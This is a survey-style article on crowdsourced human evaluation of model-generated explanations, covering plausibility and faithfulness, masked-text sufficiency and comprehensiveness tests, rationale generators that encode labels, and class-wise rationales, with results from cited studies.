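# Crowdsourced human evaluation of model-generated explanations

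## Explanations, rationales and the people paid to judge them

In crowdsourced human evaluation of model-generated explanations, paid online workers assess the reasons that AI models, or other software, produce for the models' answers. Researchers show an explanation to several workers, ask each a short question about it, and turn the replies into a score. The explanations and questions vary a good deal, and an explanation that does well on one question can do badly on another.

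*WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) uses a one-line film review as its running example. The reviewer saw a film with their husband and reports that "we both thought the acting was terrible!" A model that sorts reviews into positive and negative should label this one "negative". The four words "the acting was terrible" can serve as a rationale, which is a set of words selected from the text as the reason for the label. The other thirteen words of the review are the complement. A written explanation gives the reason in a new sentence, such as "Both viewers disliked the performances."

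*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) treats a rationale as a masked copy of the text, in which some words stay and a blank value such as 0 replaces the rest. For a text X with true label Y, the system produces a rationale Z(t) to support each possible label t. The rationale is factual when t = Y and counterfactual otherwise. A film review may have no words that support "positive", but a beer review that praises the smell and complains about the taste has material for both labels.

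Written explanations can include information that is not in the text being explained. Narang and colleagues give the example of a city government that denied protesters a permit "because they feared violence". "They" means the government, since governments sometimes fear violence from protesters, and no selection of words from the sentence expresses that reason. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a language model writes out before its answer.

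A counterfactual explanation describes a hypothetical change to the text that would change the model's answer. For example, had the reviewer called the acting superb, the model would have answered "positive". The similarly named counterfactual rationale consists of words that are already in the text. Neuron descriptions differ more from the other kinds of explanation. Each one labels a neuron, one of the small numerical units that make up a neural network, with a phrase such as "responds to complaints about acting". The label should hold across every input, not just one review.

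### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that earlier researchers often treated as one. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans". Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the reasoning that produced the model's answer.

Suppose the film-review model learned from reviews in which people who mentioned a husband were mostly complaining, and the word "husband" now makes it answer "negative". The rationale "the acting was terrible" is then plausible but unfaithful. Most readers would reject "husband" as a rationale, even though it is faithful. A worker who sees only the review, the label and the highlighted words cannot tell that the model relied on "husband".

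Real models do pick up such cues. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, recall a classifier that told documents about Christianity from documents about atheism with 94% accuracy by relying on words in the headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". Chang and colleagues describe a stranger possibility. Some systems have a generator that picks the rationale and a predictor that sees only the rationale and gives the label. The two can settle on a code in which a lone comma stands for one label and a lone full stop for the other. The comma really is what the predictor used, so as an account of the predictor it is faithful, but it tells a reader nothing. (It also leaves out how the generator recognised the label to begin with, which is where the work went on.)

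*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that is convincing towards the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a lay reader may be convinced by a medical explanation full of technical terms when a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning. A plausibility score from crowd workers therefore measures how convincing an explanation is to readers like them.

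Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should have no part in measuring faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check an explanation against it would not have needed the explanation. This seems right for direct ratings, since the number of workers who approve of "the acting was terrible" has no bearing on the husband problem. The argument is less decisive when researchers compare a worker's guess with what the model did, because the score then depends partly on the model's behaviour.

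### How a crowd platform works

For years, researchers usually found such workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks that Amazon closed on September 30, 2026. The researcher, called the requester, wrote a task, set the payment and decided how many workers should answer each item. Workers browsed the listings, skipped tasks that paid too little for the effort, and submitted answers to the others. They were paid when the requester approved their answers, though the requester could also reject them. If the requester did neither within a set time, Amazon approved the answers automatically. Prolific, another platform researchers use, works in much the same way.

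Asking several workers about the same item turns individual opinions into a measurement. Amazon recommended this to check quality and to notice bias on subjective questions. Narang and colleagues, for instance, took 100 examples from each of their datasets and had five workers judge each one. Workers saw the text, the model's label and the explanation, and answered whether the explanation supports the label. An explanation counted as correct if at least three of the five said it did.

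That means collecting 500 judgements to produce one percentage. A majority vote also loses information, because a three-to-two vote counts the same as a five-to-none vote. *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for written explanations of answers about images, averages the workers' scores for each explanation, which preserves the difference. Neither method corrects for inattentive workers, so screening and pay also matter.

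### Why researchers turned to human judges

A much cheaper way to score an explanation is to compare it by computer with a reference explanation that a person produced earlier.

The usual measure for rationales is word-level F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's highlighted words that are also in the reference, and R is the share of the reference words that the model highlighted. If the reference is "the acting was terrible" and the model highlights only "terrible", P is 1 and R is 1/4, so F1 is only 0.4, even though few readers would object to the highlight.

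Researchers borrowed BLEU from machine translation to evaluate written explanations. BLEU counts how many of the words and short word sequences in the new text also occur in the reference, and penalizes texts that are too short. Suppose the reference is again "The acting was terrible". "Both viewers disliked the performances" shares only the word "the" with it. "The acting was not terrible" means the opposite of the reference, but shares four of its five words and half of its word pairs with it.

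The same thing happens with real outputs. On a set of film reviews, the highlights from the larger model that Narang and colleagues trained scored 31.5 out of 100 on word-level F1, yet the crowd approved 94% of the sampled explanations. When the researchers highlighted reviews by hand, they scored 29.1, so a competent person may get about 30. The gap between 31.5 and 94 somewhat overstates the disagreement between the two measures, because workers saw one highlighted passage at a time. They could reject a bad passage but could not notice a missing one, while F1 counts both kinds of mistake.

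Camburu and colleagues found that BLEU made a model's explanations look better than they were. Their data consist of pairs of sentences with a label for whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and workers on Mechanical Turk wrote an explanation for each label. Each test pair had three human explanations. The third scored 22.51 on BLEU against the other two, and the model's explanations scored 22.40 against the same two, which would suggest that the model explains about as well as a person. The researchers then marked the first 100 test items by hand. Among the 80 where the model had the label right, 34.68% of the explanations were correct, with part marks for incomplete ones.

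They then built two more models, which scored 24.14 and 27.58 on BLEU, and 49.8% and 64.27% on the hand marking. BLEU therefore put the three models in the same order as the hand marking, and it may be useful for comparing similar systems trained on the same data. But the absolute scores are misleading, because the model that scored 27.58, well above the human score, lost about a third of the marks when its explanations were marked by hand.

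Within a set of outputs, automatic measures correlate only weakly with human scores. *e-ViL* compares the two for 3,566 generated explanations by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The highest correlation on any dataset was 0.293. On the dataset with the most complex and speculative explanations, BLEU and two similar measures had no statistically significant correlation with human scores, plausibly because there were more good ways to explain the same answer. Word-overlap measures such as BLEU may partly reflect grammar. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022), BLEU agreed well with human ratings of grammar but clearly disagreed with ratings of whether an explanation was sufficient and concise, and people approved of a noticeable share of the explanations with low BLEU scores.

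Scoring explanations by their similarity to a reference works only if the reference is good, and often it isn't. Camburu and colleagues checked 1,000 of their crowd-written explanations and found an error rate of 9.62%, rising to 19.55% for sentence pairs in which the first implies the second. CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with crowd-written explanations, is much worse. For a question about what you fill with ink to print, the answer is "printer" and the reference explanation is "health complications". Narang and colleagues' crowd workers approved only 16% of the CoS-E references, compared with 30% of the model's explanations. A model that matched those references more closely would have scored higher on BLEU, but readers would probably have approved fewer of its explanations.

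Better references would help only partly. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that on a subjective task such as detecting hate speech, people with different backgrounds give different labels and reasons, and a single reference makes one of those views the standard. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, calls human evaluation "almost necessary" for written explanations. It is also expensive, and Sun notes that researchers often run it on only a small subset of the output, as a quality check.

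Whether the CoS-E explanations are bad depends on what one wants from an explanation. In *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023) trained one language model to answer CoS-E questions unaided and another to answer them with the human explanations. Accuracy was 69.5% without the explanations and 87.8% with them. The explanations that people had dismissed as noise evidently contained something a model could use, though an explanation that merely repeats the right answer would also help in this way.

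### Choosing the claim

Designing an evaluation therefore starts with choosing which claim the score should support. Four claims are common, and each has its own task.

- People find the explanation convincing. Workers see the text, the model's answer and the explanation, and either say whether the explanation supports the answer or rate it on a scale. This measures plausibility.
- The explanation contains the relevant information. For rationales the fitting test is a masked-text task, in which workers see only the rationale, or only the complement, and guess the label. If they guess well from the rationale, it has sufficiency. If they guess badly from the complement, the rationale has comprehensiveness, because it left little behind. (The same two words also name automatic tests in which the model, and not a person, reads the masked text.)
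- The explanation lets people predict the model. Workers see an input and an explanation and guess what the model will answer. Researchers call this forward simulation, and the property it measures simulatability.
- The explanation helps people decide well. Workers make a decision of their own with the model's advice in front of them, some with the explanation and some without. The score is how often they decide correctly, or how often they accept good advice and reject bad advice.

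The information claim and the prediction claim are easy to confuse because workers guess a label in both tasks. Narang and colleagues mention a crude system whose only rule is that a review containing the word "terrible" is negative. They then imagine the review "This movie was anything but terrible!" A worker asked for the review's true label will answer "positive", while a worker who knows the rule and has to predict the system's output will correctly answer "negative". The rule explains the system perfectly, but the word "terrible" on its own is misleading evidence about the film. For somebody deciding whether to see the film, the rule is useful mainly because it shows that the system's advice should be ignored here.

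None of the four claims is a claim of faithfulness, though prediction comes closest. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss forward simulation by crowd workers as a way to check whether an explanation leads to the same decisions as the model. If the decisions differ, something is wrong with the explanation, but matching decisions show that it is faithful only if we also assume that two systems with the same answers must have reached them by the same reasoning. The examples of the husband and the terrible acting are enough to cast doubt on that assumption.

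Users' good decisions are even weaker evidence that an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose highlights are unrelated to that reasoning. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights, so they accept the model's correct answers, reject its mistakes and make better decisions than they would have otherwise.

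## Masking part of a text to test a rationale

In the masked-text task, if a rationale is good, workers should guess accurately when they see only the rationale (sufficiency) and at chance level when they see only the rest of the text (comprehensiveness).

Using only one form of the test can mislead. For example, one review of a beer's appearance calls the beer "really cloudy", says that it "looks pretty gross, actually, like swamp water" and complains of "no lacing" (lacing is the foam that clings to the glass). If a system gives "pretty gross" as its rationale, anybody who sees only those two words will guess that the review is negative, so the rationale is sufficient. But somebody who sees only the rest of the review will guess the same from "like swamp water", so the rationale isn't comprehensive.

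With two equally common labels, chance accuracy is 50%. Accuracy below chance is no better than accuracy above it, because workers who are wrong 70% of the time are still getting information from the unmasked text, even though it points to the wrong label. This might happen with a mixed review if masking the rationale hides the complaints and leaves the praise.

### The formal conditions

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, put these requirements into symbols. X is the text, Y its label, R the rationale and Rᶜ the complement. For the word at position i, the mask value zᵢ is 1 if the word belongs to the rationale and 0 if it doesn't. A good rationale meets three conditions:

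- Sufficiency: p(Y | R) = p(Y | X). Somebody who knows only the rationale should give each label the same probability as somebody who knows the whole text.
- Comprehensiveness: H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which is 0 bits when the label is certain and 1 bit when two labels are equally likely. The complement must leave the label more uncertain than the rationale does, by at least a margin h.
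- Compactness: Σ zᵢ ≤ s and Σ |zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁| ≤ c. The first sum counts the words in the rationale. The second counts the switches between selected and unselected words, so c limits the number of separate pieces.

Without the compactness condition, the whole text would be a perfect rationale for itself.

The share of workers who guess correctly only roughly approximates these probabilities. If a review praises and complains equally, its rationale should leave readers unsure whether the review is positive or negative. A rationale that contains only complaints fails the sufficiency condition, yet workers will guess "negative" and may well be marked correct.

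### Rationales that work as a code

The comprehensiveness condition is mainly meant to rule out what Yu and colleagues call degeneration. They imagine a generator that has access to the whole text and the label, and selects the first word if the label is 0 and the last word if it is 1. A predictor that has learned this convention gets every label right from a single word, so H(Y | R) is 0 and the rationale is both sufficient and very compact. But nearly all of the real evidence is still in the complement, so H(Y | Rᶜ) is also about 0 and the comprehensiveness condition fails for any useful margin h. The code of commas and full stops from the previous section passes and fails the same conditions.

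A generator can also use colour words as a code, which is less obvious. Yu and colleagues trained a 2016 system with only a generator and a predictor on reviews of the appearance of beers. They penalized rationales with more than three pieces or more than a fifth of the words. The generator tended to select colours, such as "dark-brown/black color" from a positive review that also mentioned a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so a generator can nearly always find a colour word and can select some colours for good reviews and others for bad ones. The predictor got 76.4% of labels right from such rationales, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full reviews.

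This is suggestive but not conclusive, since drinkers might prefer the look of dark beers, in which case the colour would be real evidence. A second result is stronger. The researchers built a generator that first predicts the label and then uses that prediction to select words, so it can easily signal the label through its choice of words. From rationales of about eight words, its predictor reached 87.0%, almost the same as the 87.1% from full reviews. Another predictor, trained on the complements, reached 85.8%, compared with 83.1% when the rationales were random selections of words. The generator therefore removed less of the evidence than random selection did, despite being almost perfect by the first test.

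To fix this, they add a third model, a complement predictor, which predicts the label from the words the generator left out. If Lₚ is the predictor's error and L꜀ the complement predictor's error, the generator receives a penalty of max(Lₚ − L꜀ + h, 0), which is zero once L꜀ exceeds Lₚ by at least the margin h. With this penalty, accuracy from the complements fell from 85.8% to 73.6%, while accuracy from the rationales fell only from 87.0% to 85.3%. This is a clear improvement, though 73.6% is still far above chance. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) still lists generators that encode the label among the problems with this kind of system.

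A follow-up, *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), added a comma or a full stop to the start of each beer review, chosen to match the label most of the time. The label was the reviewer's opinion of the smell, which the first sentence rarely discusses. When the mark matched the label 80% of the time, the 2016 system selected the first sentence in 99.9% of reviews, and its word-level F1 against human highlights was 3.4 out of 100, down from 63.4 at 70% agreement. Accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 83.3%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure.

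In all of these tests, the masked text is given to another model, trained alongside the generator or on its output. That model can learn a code in which the generator signals the label through an arbitrary token, such as a comma. Crowd workers don't know the code, so a worker who sees only a comma has to guess. Using crowd workers in the rationale-only test therefore exposes many codes that a trained predictor misses.

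Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, measured how far models and human readers can diverge. They repeatedly deleted the least important word of an input as long as the model's answer stayed the same. A question about what Tesla spent Astor's money on shrank to the single word "did", yet the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. They then took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly and gave the originals to one group of crowd workers and the shortened versions to another. Only the questions were shortened, so workers could still see the whole passage or image. The workers' F1 score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on questions about a passage, and their accuracy fell from 76.1% to 40.6% on questions about an image. The model's accuracy was 100% on both versions by construction.

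The results of their third task, which asks whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither, are easy to misread. Accuracy on implications dropped from 76.4% to 27.7%, but on contradictions only from 76.2% to 60.6%. One or two words of the second sentence are unlikely to preserve a contradiction that well. Workers who saw so little text probably favoured one label when guessing, which made items with that label look informative. This is a reason to balance the labels in a masked-text task and to report accuracy over all of them.

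People can also infer a label from the positions of the highlighted words, if the display shows them. In the e-SNLI data, which has the same sort of sentence pair, workers highlighted words under rules described in *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019). If the label was "contradiction", they had to highlight something in both sentences, and if it was "neutral", they could highlight only the second. So a pair with no highlights in the first sentence must be neutral, whatever the words say. In *What to Learn, and How* (2021), a model trained partly on these human highlights could tell the label from them nearly 100% of the time, and the researchers suspected that the highlights leaked the label. The rules would explain such a leak. Showing workers these rationales with the words in their original positions risks the same problem.

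### What two raters could tell from the complement

People already fail on coded rationales, but it is still useful to test them on the complement, the text outside the rationale. As the beer review with the swamp water shows, a rationale can make perfect sense to a reader and still leave out most of the evidence.

Yu and colleagues ran such a test on the beer reviews. They replaced each word of the rationale with an asterisk and compared the 2016 system with their own, which has the complement predictor and the generator that predicts the label first. They shuffled the texts so the raters couldn't tell which system had masked each one. Only two people, neither of whom had written the paper, rated the texts, so this was not a crowd study, although the task would transfer easily to a crowd platform.

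The raters first had to guess whether the review was positive or negative. They then said whether the visible words were enough to judge by, and answered "unknown" if their guess had been random. The guess came first because raters who can choose "unknown" at once may not bother to look for clues, and the complement will then seem to contain fewer clues than it does.

| | 2016 system | System with complement predictor |
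|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" answers | 43.5% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy, all items | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Accuracy, items not marked "unknown" | 69.0% | 66.3% |
| Accuracy, "unknown" items (derived) | about 56% | about 51% |

The last row can be calculated from the other three. If u is the share of "unknown" answers, A the overall accuracy and K the accuracy on the remaining items, then the accuracy on "unknown" items is (A − (1 − u)K) / u. This gives (63.5 − 0.565 × 69.0) / 0.435, or 56.4%, for the 2016 system and (58.0 − 0.46 × 66.3) / 0.54, or 50.9%, for the newer one.

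So the raters were right when they said they were guessing at random about the newer system's complements. With the older system they did slightly better than chance, at 56%, which suggests that they were picking up faint clues without trusting them. Whether 56% is really different from 50% depends on the number of guesses. The standard error would be about five percentage points with 100 guesses and less than two with 1,000.

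Discarding the guesses on "unknown" items, or never asking for them, would hide a large part of the difference between the systems. Overall accuracy differs by 5.5 points. If the newer system had only produced more "unknown" answers, with accuracy unchanged within each group, overall accuracy would have dropped by 1.3 points, from 63.5% to 62.2%. The other four points or so come from less accurate guesses, mostly on "unknown" items.

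The raters also misjudged in the other direction. When they thought they had enough information, they were wrong about a third of the time. On a subset of 50 items, they agreed with each other 76% of the time on whether to answer "unknown". Two people who each gave that answer at random half the time would agree on about 50% of items, so the raters do share some judgement, but the answer also depends a good deal on who is rating.

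Neither system reached chance overall. Raters still thought that 46% of the better system's complements contained enough information to make a decision. The study supports the claim that the newer rationales are more comprehensive than the old ones, but not that they are comprehensive.

### Showing only the rationale to a crowd

Crowd studies have mostly used the other form of the task. In an early study, *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) selected ten words from each of 500 film reviews and asked several workers on Mechanical Turk to infer the sentiment from those words. The workers' combined answer matched the model's label for 84.4% of reviews, which the researchers note is higher than the 83.3% reported for people who read the original reviews.

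The result probably arose because workers could answer "neutral" and the researchers left those reviews out when they calculated accuracy, which removed many of the hardest items. It is less likely that ten words told readers more than the full review. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) reports a similar study with 30 university students and 50 reviews, in which accuracy was 90.1% with the paper's own method and 83.0% and 84.1% with two older ones. The researchers again excluded undecided answers but recorded how many there were, which is the minimum needed to interpret the accuracy. Requiring a guess on every item, as the beer study did, avoids the problem.

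Workers' accuracy with a rationale means little unless we know how well they could guess from other words in the same text. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) included this comparison in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. Their system, FRESH, selects words from a text and trains a separate classifier on only those words. They tested it on film reviews and on a reading task in which workers judge whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is right. For each task, they produced several rationales for each of 100 items, some as one continuous passage and some as scattered words. Three workers judged each rationale, and the majority answer counted.

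| Source of the rationale | Films, one passage | Films, scattered words | Reading, one passage | Reading, scattered words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 84% | 65% | 65% | 58% |
| 2016 system | 88% | 84% | 57% | 66% |
| FRESH | 92% | 87% | 69% | 65% |

With rationales that people had marked, workers reached 99% on films and 87% on the reading task.

FRESH's 92% is eight points above the 84% for a random passage of the same length. The random score is high because the reviews ran to more than 700 words and the rationales covered about 30% of the text, and 200 or so consecutive words from a film review will often reveal whether the writer liked the film. With 100 items, the eight-point difference has a standard error of roughly 4.5 points if we treat the two results as independent, so it is suggestive at best. With scattered words, the gain over random selection is 22 points, which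 is much more convincing. On the reading task, FRESH beats random selection by four points for passages and seven for scattered words, but either difference could be due to chance. Rationales marked by people did far better on that task, so it was possible to do.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, studied how much text a reader needs. Many systems look for the shortest rationale that preserves the model's answer, on the assumption that short rationales are easier for people. Shen and colleagues built LimitedInk, which selects a rationale of any chosen length. For each of 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly, they made rationales containing 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the text, and random selections of the same lengths.

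That gives ten versions of every review, and a worker who saw several of them would gradually piece the review together. Jain and colleagues had a similar problem, and told workers on the reading task who had seen a similar passage before to use only the current one. Because people can't deliberately forget what they have read, Shen and colleagues prevented repeats. They divided 200 qualified workers into ten groups of 20, and divided the reviews into batches of five. In each batch, the first group saw the first review at 10%, the second at 20%, and so on up to 50%. The second group saw the first review at 20%, the second at 30%, and the last at 10%. Five groups rotated through the rationales this way, and the other five through the random selections. Workers read every version, none saw the same review twice, and each saw all five lengths. This design slowed recruitment. After six days,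 110 of the 200 workers had taken part and had completed 1,169 of the 1,400 assignments.

When workers saw 10% of the text, they were right 61% of the time with the rationales and 63% with random words. Rationales did better than random words at 40% of the text, where the workers' F1 score for each label was about 0.8 with rationales and about 0.7 with random words. Their accuracy levelled off at around that length. Earlier systems had usually extracted 10% to 30% of these same reviews.

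The shortest rationales gave no visible benefit, which is a poor result for a method meant to pick out the words that matter. But the result at 10% doesn't show that the rationales were worse than random words. Each of the two figures is based on about 585 guesses, so the standard error of the difference is nearly three points. The researchers do report a significant difference (p = 0.02), but that test compares how often workers answered "positive" or "negative" and doesn't directly measure how often they were right.

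Pay may have played a part. Each assignment paid 20 cents and contained five excerpts totaling about one and a half reviews, probably around 1,000 words. A worker who read it all at 250 words a minute would have earned about $3 an hour, so many must have been tempted to skim. Skimming would hide some of a rationale's advantage, though the clear gap at 40% means a fair number of workers were reading.

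Accuracies from these studies can't be compared directly, because Jain and colleagues scored the majority answer of three workers. If three independent workers are each right 75% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time (0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25). A random baseline from another paper therefore can't replace one from the same study.

### Choices that decide what the score means

The choice of mask symbol affects how workers read the text. If the researcher deletes the hidden words, the remaining words can form a new sentence. Without "not", for example, "the acting was not terrible" becomes "the acting was terrible", the opposite of what the reviewer wrote. Some mark has to show the gap, but the mark also reveals something about the hidden words. In *PALRACE* (2021), readers chose up to five important words in a passage, and others answered a question from those words alone, with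 every hidden letter replaced by "z". This shows the length of each hidden word, and a three-letter gap before "good" makes a reader think of "not". One asterisk per word, as in the beer study, hides the length of each word but not the number of words.

Shen and colleagues replaced hidden stretches with ellipses of random length so that workers couldn't infer the length of the review. If length correlates with the label, for example because angry reviewers write more, workers could do better than chance without reading the text. Complements need the same precaution, because a system that selects longer rationales for one label leaves wider gaps in those texts.

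The random baseline has to match the rationale in the number of pieces as well as the number of words. In the film results of Jain and colleagues, random words scored 84% when they formed one passage and 65% when scattered. Comparing a continuous rationale with scattered random words would have given the system a 27-point advantage, mostly because connected text is easier to understand. Shen and colleagues gave their random selections the average number of pieces that LimitedInk produced at each length.

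A confidence question helps separate informed guesses from lucky ones. Shen and colleagues used a five-point scale with a description of each point. The lowest point meant that the worker had guessed at random, and the middle one meant that the visible words seemed positive or negative but might not be typical of the whole review. The middle option is useful because a short rationale often looks clear but is unrepresentative. Shen and colleagues point out that a system that selects each word independently can pick "life-affirming" and leave out the "not" before it.

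Workers' confidence ratings can't replace the accuracy of their guesses. In Jain and colleagues' reading task, workers who saw continuous passages from the 2016 system rated their confidence at 2.90 out of 4 and were right 57% of the time. With scattered words from the same system, their confidence was lower, at 2.45, but they were right 66% of the time. Workers were presumably more confident with the continuous passages because they read more smoothly.

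Researchers should also decide early whether to use texts that the model got wrong. Shen and colleagues left them out, so the model's label always matched the true label and it was clear what counted as a correct guess. They therefore didn't test rationales for wrong answers, where a persuasive selection of words could do the most harm.

### What has replaced the task

Researchers now rarely use the masked-text task with human readers. Sun describes agreement with human highlights as the common stand-in for plausibility, and the toolkit *EvalxNLP* (2025) measures plausibility entirely by this overlap. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are now mainly automatic scores. DeYoung and colleagues define comprehensiveness as the drop in the model's confidence in its original answer when the rationale is removed, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.40 scores 0.55. Sufficiency is the drop when the model sees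 only the rationale, and a smaller drop is better.

These scores cost almost nothing and can cover a whole dataset. But they again test the rationale only on the model, so they share the weakness that Feng and colleagues exposed. The question they reduced to "did" would get a sufficiency score of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the 0 it would get if the model were equally confident with the full question and with "did" alone.

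The clearest recent study with a human reader is *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026). For each of ten cases in which the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, one lawyer saw only the rationales and judged whether they supported that finding and whether they were enough to conclude that there had been a violation. The rationales of one method failed on both counts in nine cases, and those of another in seven. Many were fragments such as "the city . 6 . on an". Yet the second method had the best automatic scores of all the methods tested, with 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random selection.

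The lawyer judged whether the evidence was enough, rather than guessing the outcome. A guess would have been useless because all ten cases had the same outcome, so the lawyer could have scored 100% by always answering "violation". But the judgement relies on a reader's feeling that the evidence is or isn't enough, which was a poor guide in the beer study. With a mixture of violations and non-violations, the researchers could have asked for both a judgement and a guess. But they say that even ten cases cost thousands of euros, which partly explains why so few people run such studies.

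Other studies replace the human reader with a model. For written explanations of chest X-rays, *WeNLEX* (2026) has a vision-language model read the explanation without the image and predict whether a given finding is present. This applies the rationale-only test without the expense of human readers, but it assumes that the model gets its answer from the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) shows that language models standing in for people in prediction tasks can bypass the explanation and still predict correctly.

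## Scoring rationales for the true answer and for the opposite answer

Chang and colleagues' system makes a separate selection from a text for each possible label, and they call these selections class-wise rationales. In one of their beer reviews, the writer liked the beer's appearance. The system selected "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention" to support "positive" and "really light body like water" to support "negative". The scoring has to allow for a worker who sees only the second selection and answers "negative", because that worker is wrong about the review but has understood the selection.

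The system, CAR (class-wise adversarial rationalization), trains competing models. For the label "negative", one generator selects words from negative reviews and another selects words from positive reviews. A discriminator estimates whether a selection came from a negative review, and training rewards both generators when that estimate is high. The generator for positive reviews learns to imitate the other generator's selections wherever it can, so the generator for negative reviews does best by selecting words that positive reviews rarely contain. Selecting commas as a code for the label would not help, because every review contains commas that the other generator could also select. After training, CAR can select words for either label without access to the true one.

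### What counts as a success

Chang and colleagues tested the rationales on reviews of books, electronics, beers and hotels. For books and electronics, the worker sees one masked review and guesses whether it is positive or negative. A factual rationale succeeds when the worker guesses the true sentiment, and a counterfactual rationale succeeds when the worker guesses the opposite.

Each beer rating concerns appearance, aroma or palate (how the beer feels in the mouth), and each hotel rating concerns location, service or cleanliness. Workers must name both the aspect and the sentiment, and the rationale succeeds only if both match the intended answer. There are six possible answers, so the chance of guessing correctly falls from 50% to 16.67%. *Rationalization through Concepts* (Antognini and Faltings, 2021) uses the factual half of the same test with five aspects of beer, which lowers that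 chance to 10%.

For each dataset, Chang and colleagues set aside 100 examples, balanced between positive and negative, and showed them to Mechanical Turk workers who met an English requirement. A black square replaced each hidden word or punctuation mark. Workers had to answer every item, guessing at random if necessary. The instructions also warned them about tricks, such as "This is not bad" appearing as "This is ■ bad".

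The warning is fair to workers, but a worker who has learned to suspect a hidden "not" may reject an accurate negative rationale such as "This is ■ bad", where the square could just as well hide "very". This could explain some of the failures on factual rationales.

On the product reviews, workers guessed the true sentiment from CAR's factual rationales 91% of the time for books and 88% for electronics, compared with 81% and 79% for the 2016 system described in the previous section. CAR's counterfactual rationales succeeded 68% of the time for books and 63% for electronics.

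### What the aspect question adds

The beer results show why the researchers asked for the aspect too. The table compares CAR with the 2016 system, which makes only one selection per review, and with POST-EXP, which trains a generator for each label on top of an already trained classifier. Each cell gives the share of answers that were correct on sentiment, on aspect, and on both.

| Rationales | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
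|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 system, factual | 0.72 / 0.72 / 0.54 | 0.72 / 0.70 / 0.57 | 0.61 / 0.80 / 0.50 |
| POST-EXP, factual | 0.86 / 0.52 / 0.46 | 0.77 / 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.70 / 0.48 / 0.35 |
| CAR, factual | 0.85 / 0.72 / 0.59 | 0.81 / 0.48 / 0.42 | 0.85 / 0.75 / 0.68 |
| POST-EXP, counterfactual | 0.64 / 0.43 / 0.28 | 0.64 / 0.39 / 0.24 | 0.57 / 0.49 / 0.25 |
| CAR, counterfactual | 0.68 / 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.59 / 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.51 / 0.43 |

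We can use the three numbers in a cell to break down the failures. For CAR's factual rationales on palate, workers answered both questions correctly 68% of the time. They were right about only the sentiment 17% of the time (0.85 − 0.68), right about only the aspect 7% of the time (0.75 − 0.68), and wrong about both the remaining 8% of the time.

On appearance, POST-EXP scores slightly higher than CAR if only sentiment counts, at 0.86 against 0.85. But for 40% of POST-EXP's rationales, the worker recognized the sentiment and named the wrong aspect, compared with 26% for CAR. Words like "great" and "awful" reveal the sentiment without explaining why somebody liked or disliked the look of a beer. The joint score, which requires both the sentiment and the aspect to be correct, is 0.46 for POST-EXP and 0.59 for CAR.

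The 2016 system has the opposite weakness on palate. Workers named the aspect correctly 80% of the time, the best result in the table, but identified the sentiment correctly only 61% of the time. A plausible reason is that its single selection contains the right part of the review but includes both praise and complaints. Publishing all three numbers is useful because the joint score of 0.50 alone would hide this difference.

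The separate sentiment score can also credit workers who judged the wrong aspect. The instructions told workers to guess the sentiment for whichever aspect they had named. A worker who mistakes a comment about appearance for one about palate, and answers "palate, negative", gets credit on sentiment if the appearance rating is negative. Antognini and Faltings note that the ratings of different aspects of a beer are highly correlated, so such accidental credit is probably common.

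CAR's counterfactual rationales for aroma have the worst result in the table. Their joint score of 0.13 is below the 0.167 expected from random guessing, but the difference is too small to mean much with 100 judgements. Their aspect score of 0.17 is more informative because it is well below the 0.33 expected from guessing among three aspects. Workers mostly thought these rationales were about another aspect. Training pushes CAR to select about a tenth of the words in a beer review, and Chang and colleagues observe that it sometimes meets this target with words of the right sentiment about the wrong aspect. If a review has no complaints about the smell, any complaints CAR selects must be about something else.

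The "really light body like water" example has the same fault. The phrase comes from the review's description of how the beer feels in the mouth, but it is supposed to be evidence against the beer's appearance. Chang and colleagues present it as a selection that would trick a reader into a negative guess, and it probably would. But under their joint rule, a worker who knows a little about beer would answer "palate, negative", which counts as a failure.

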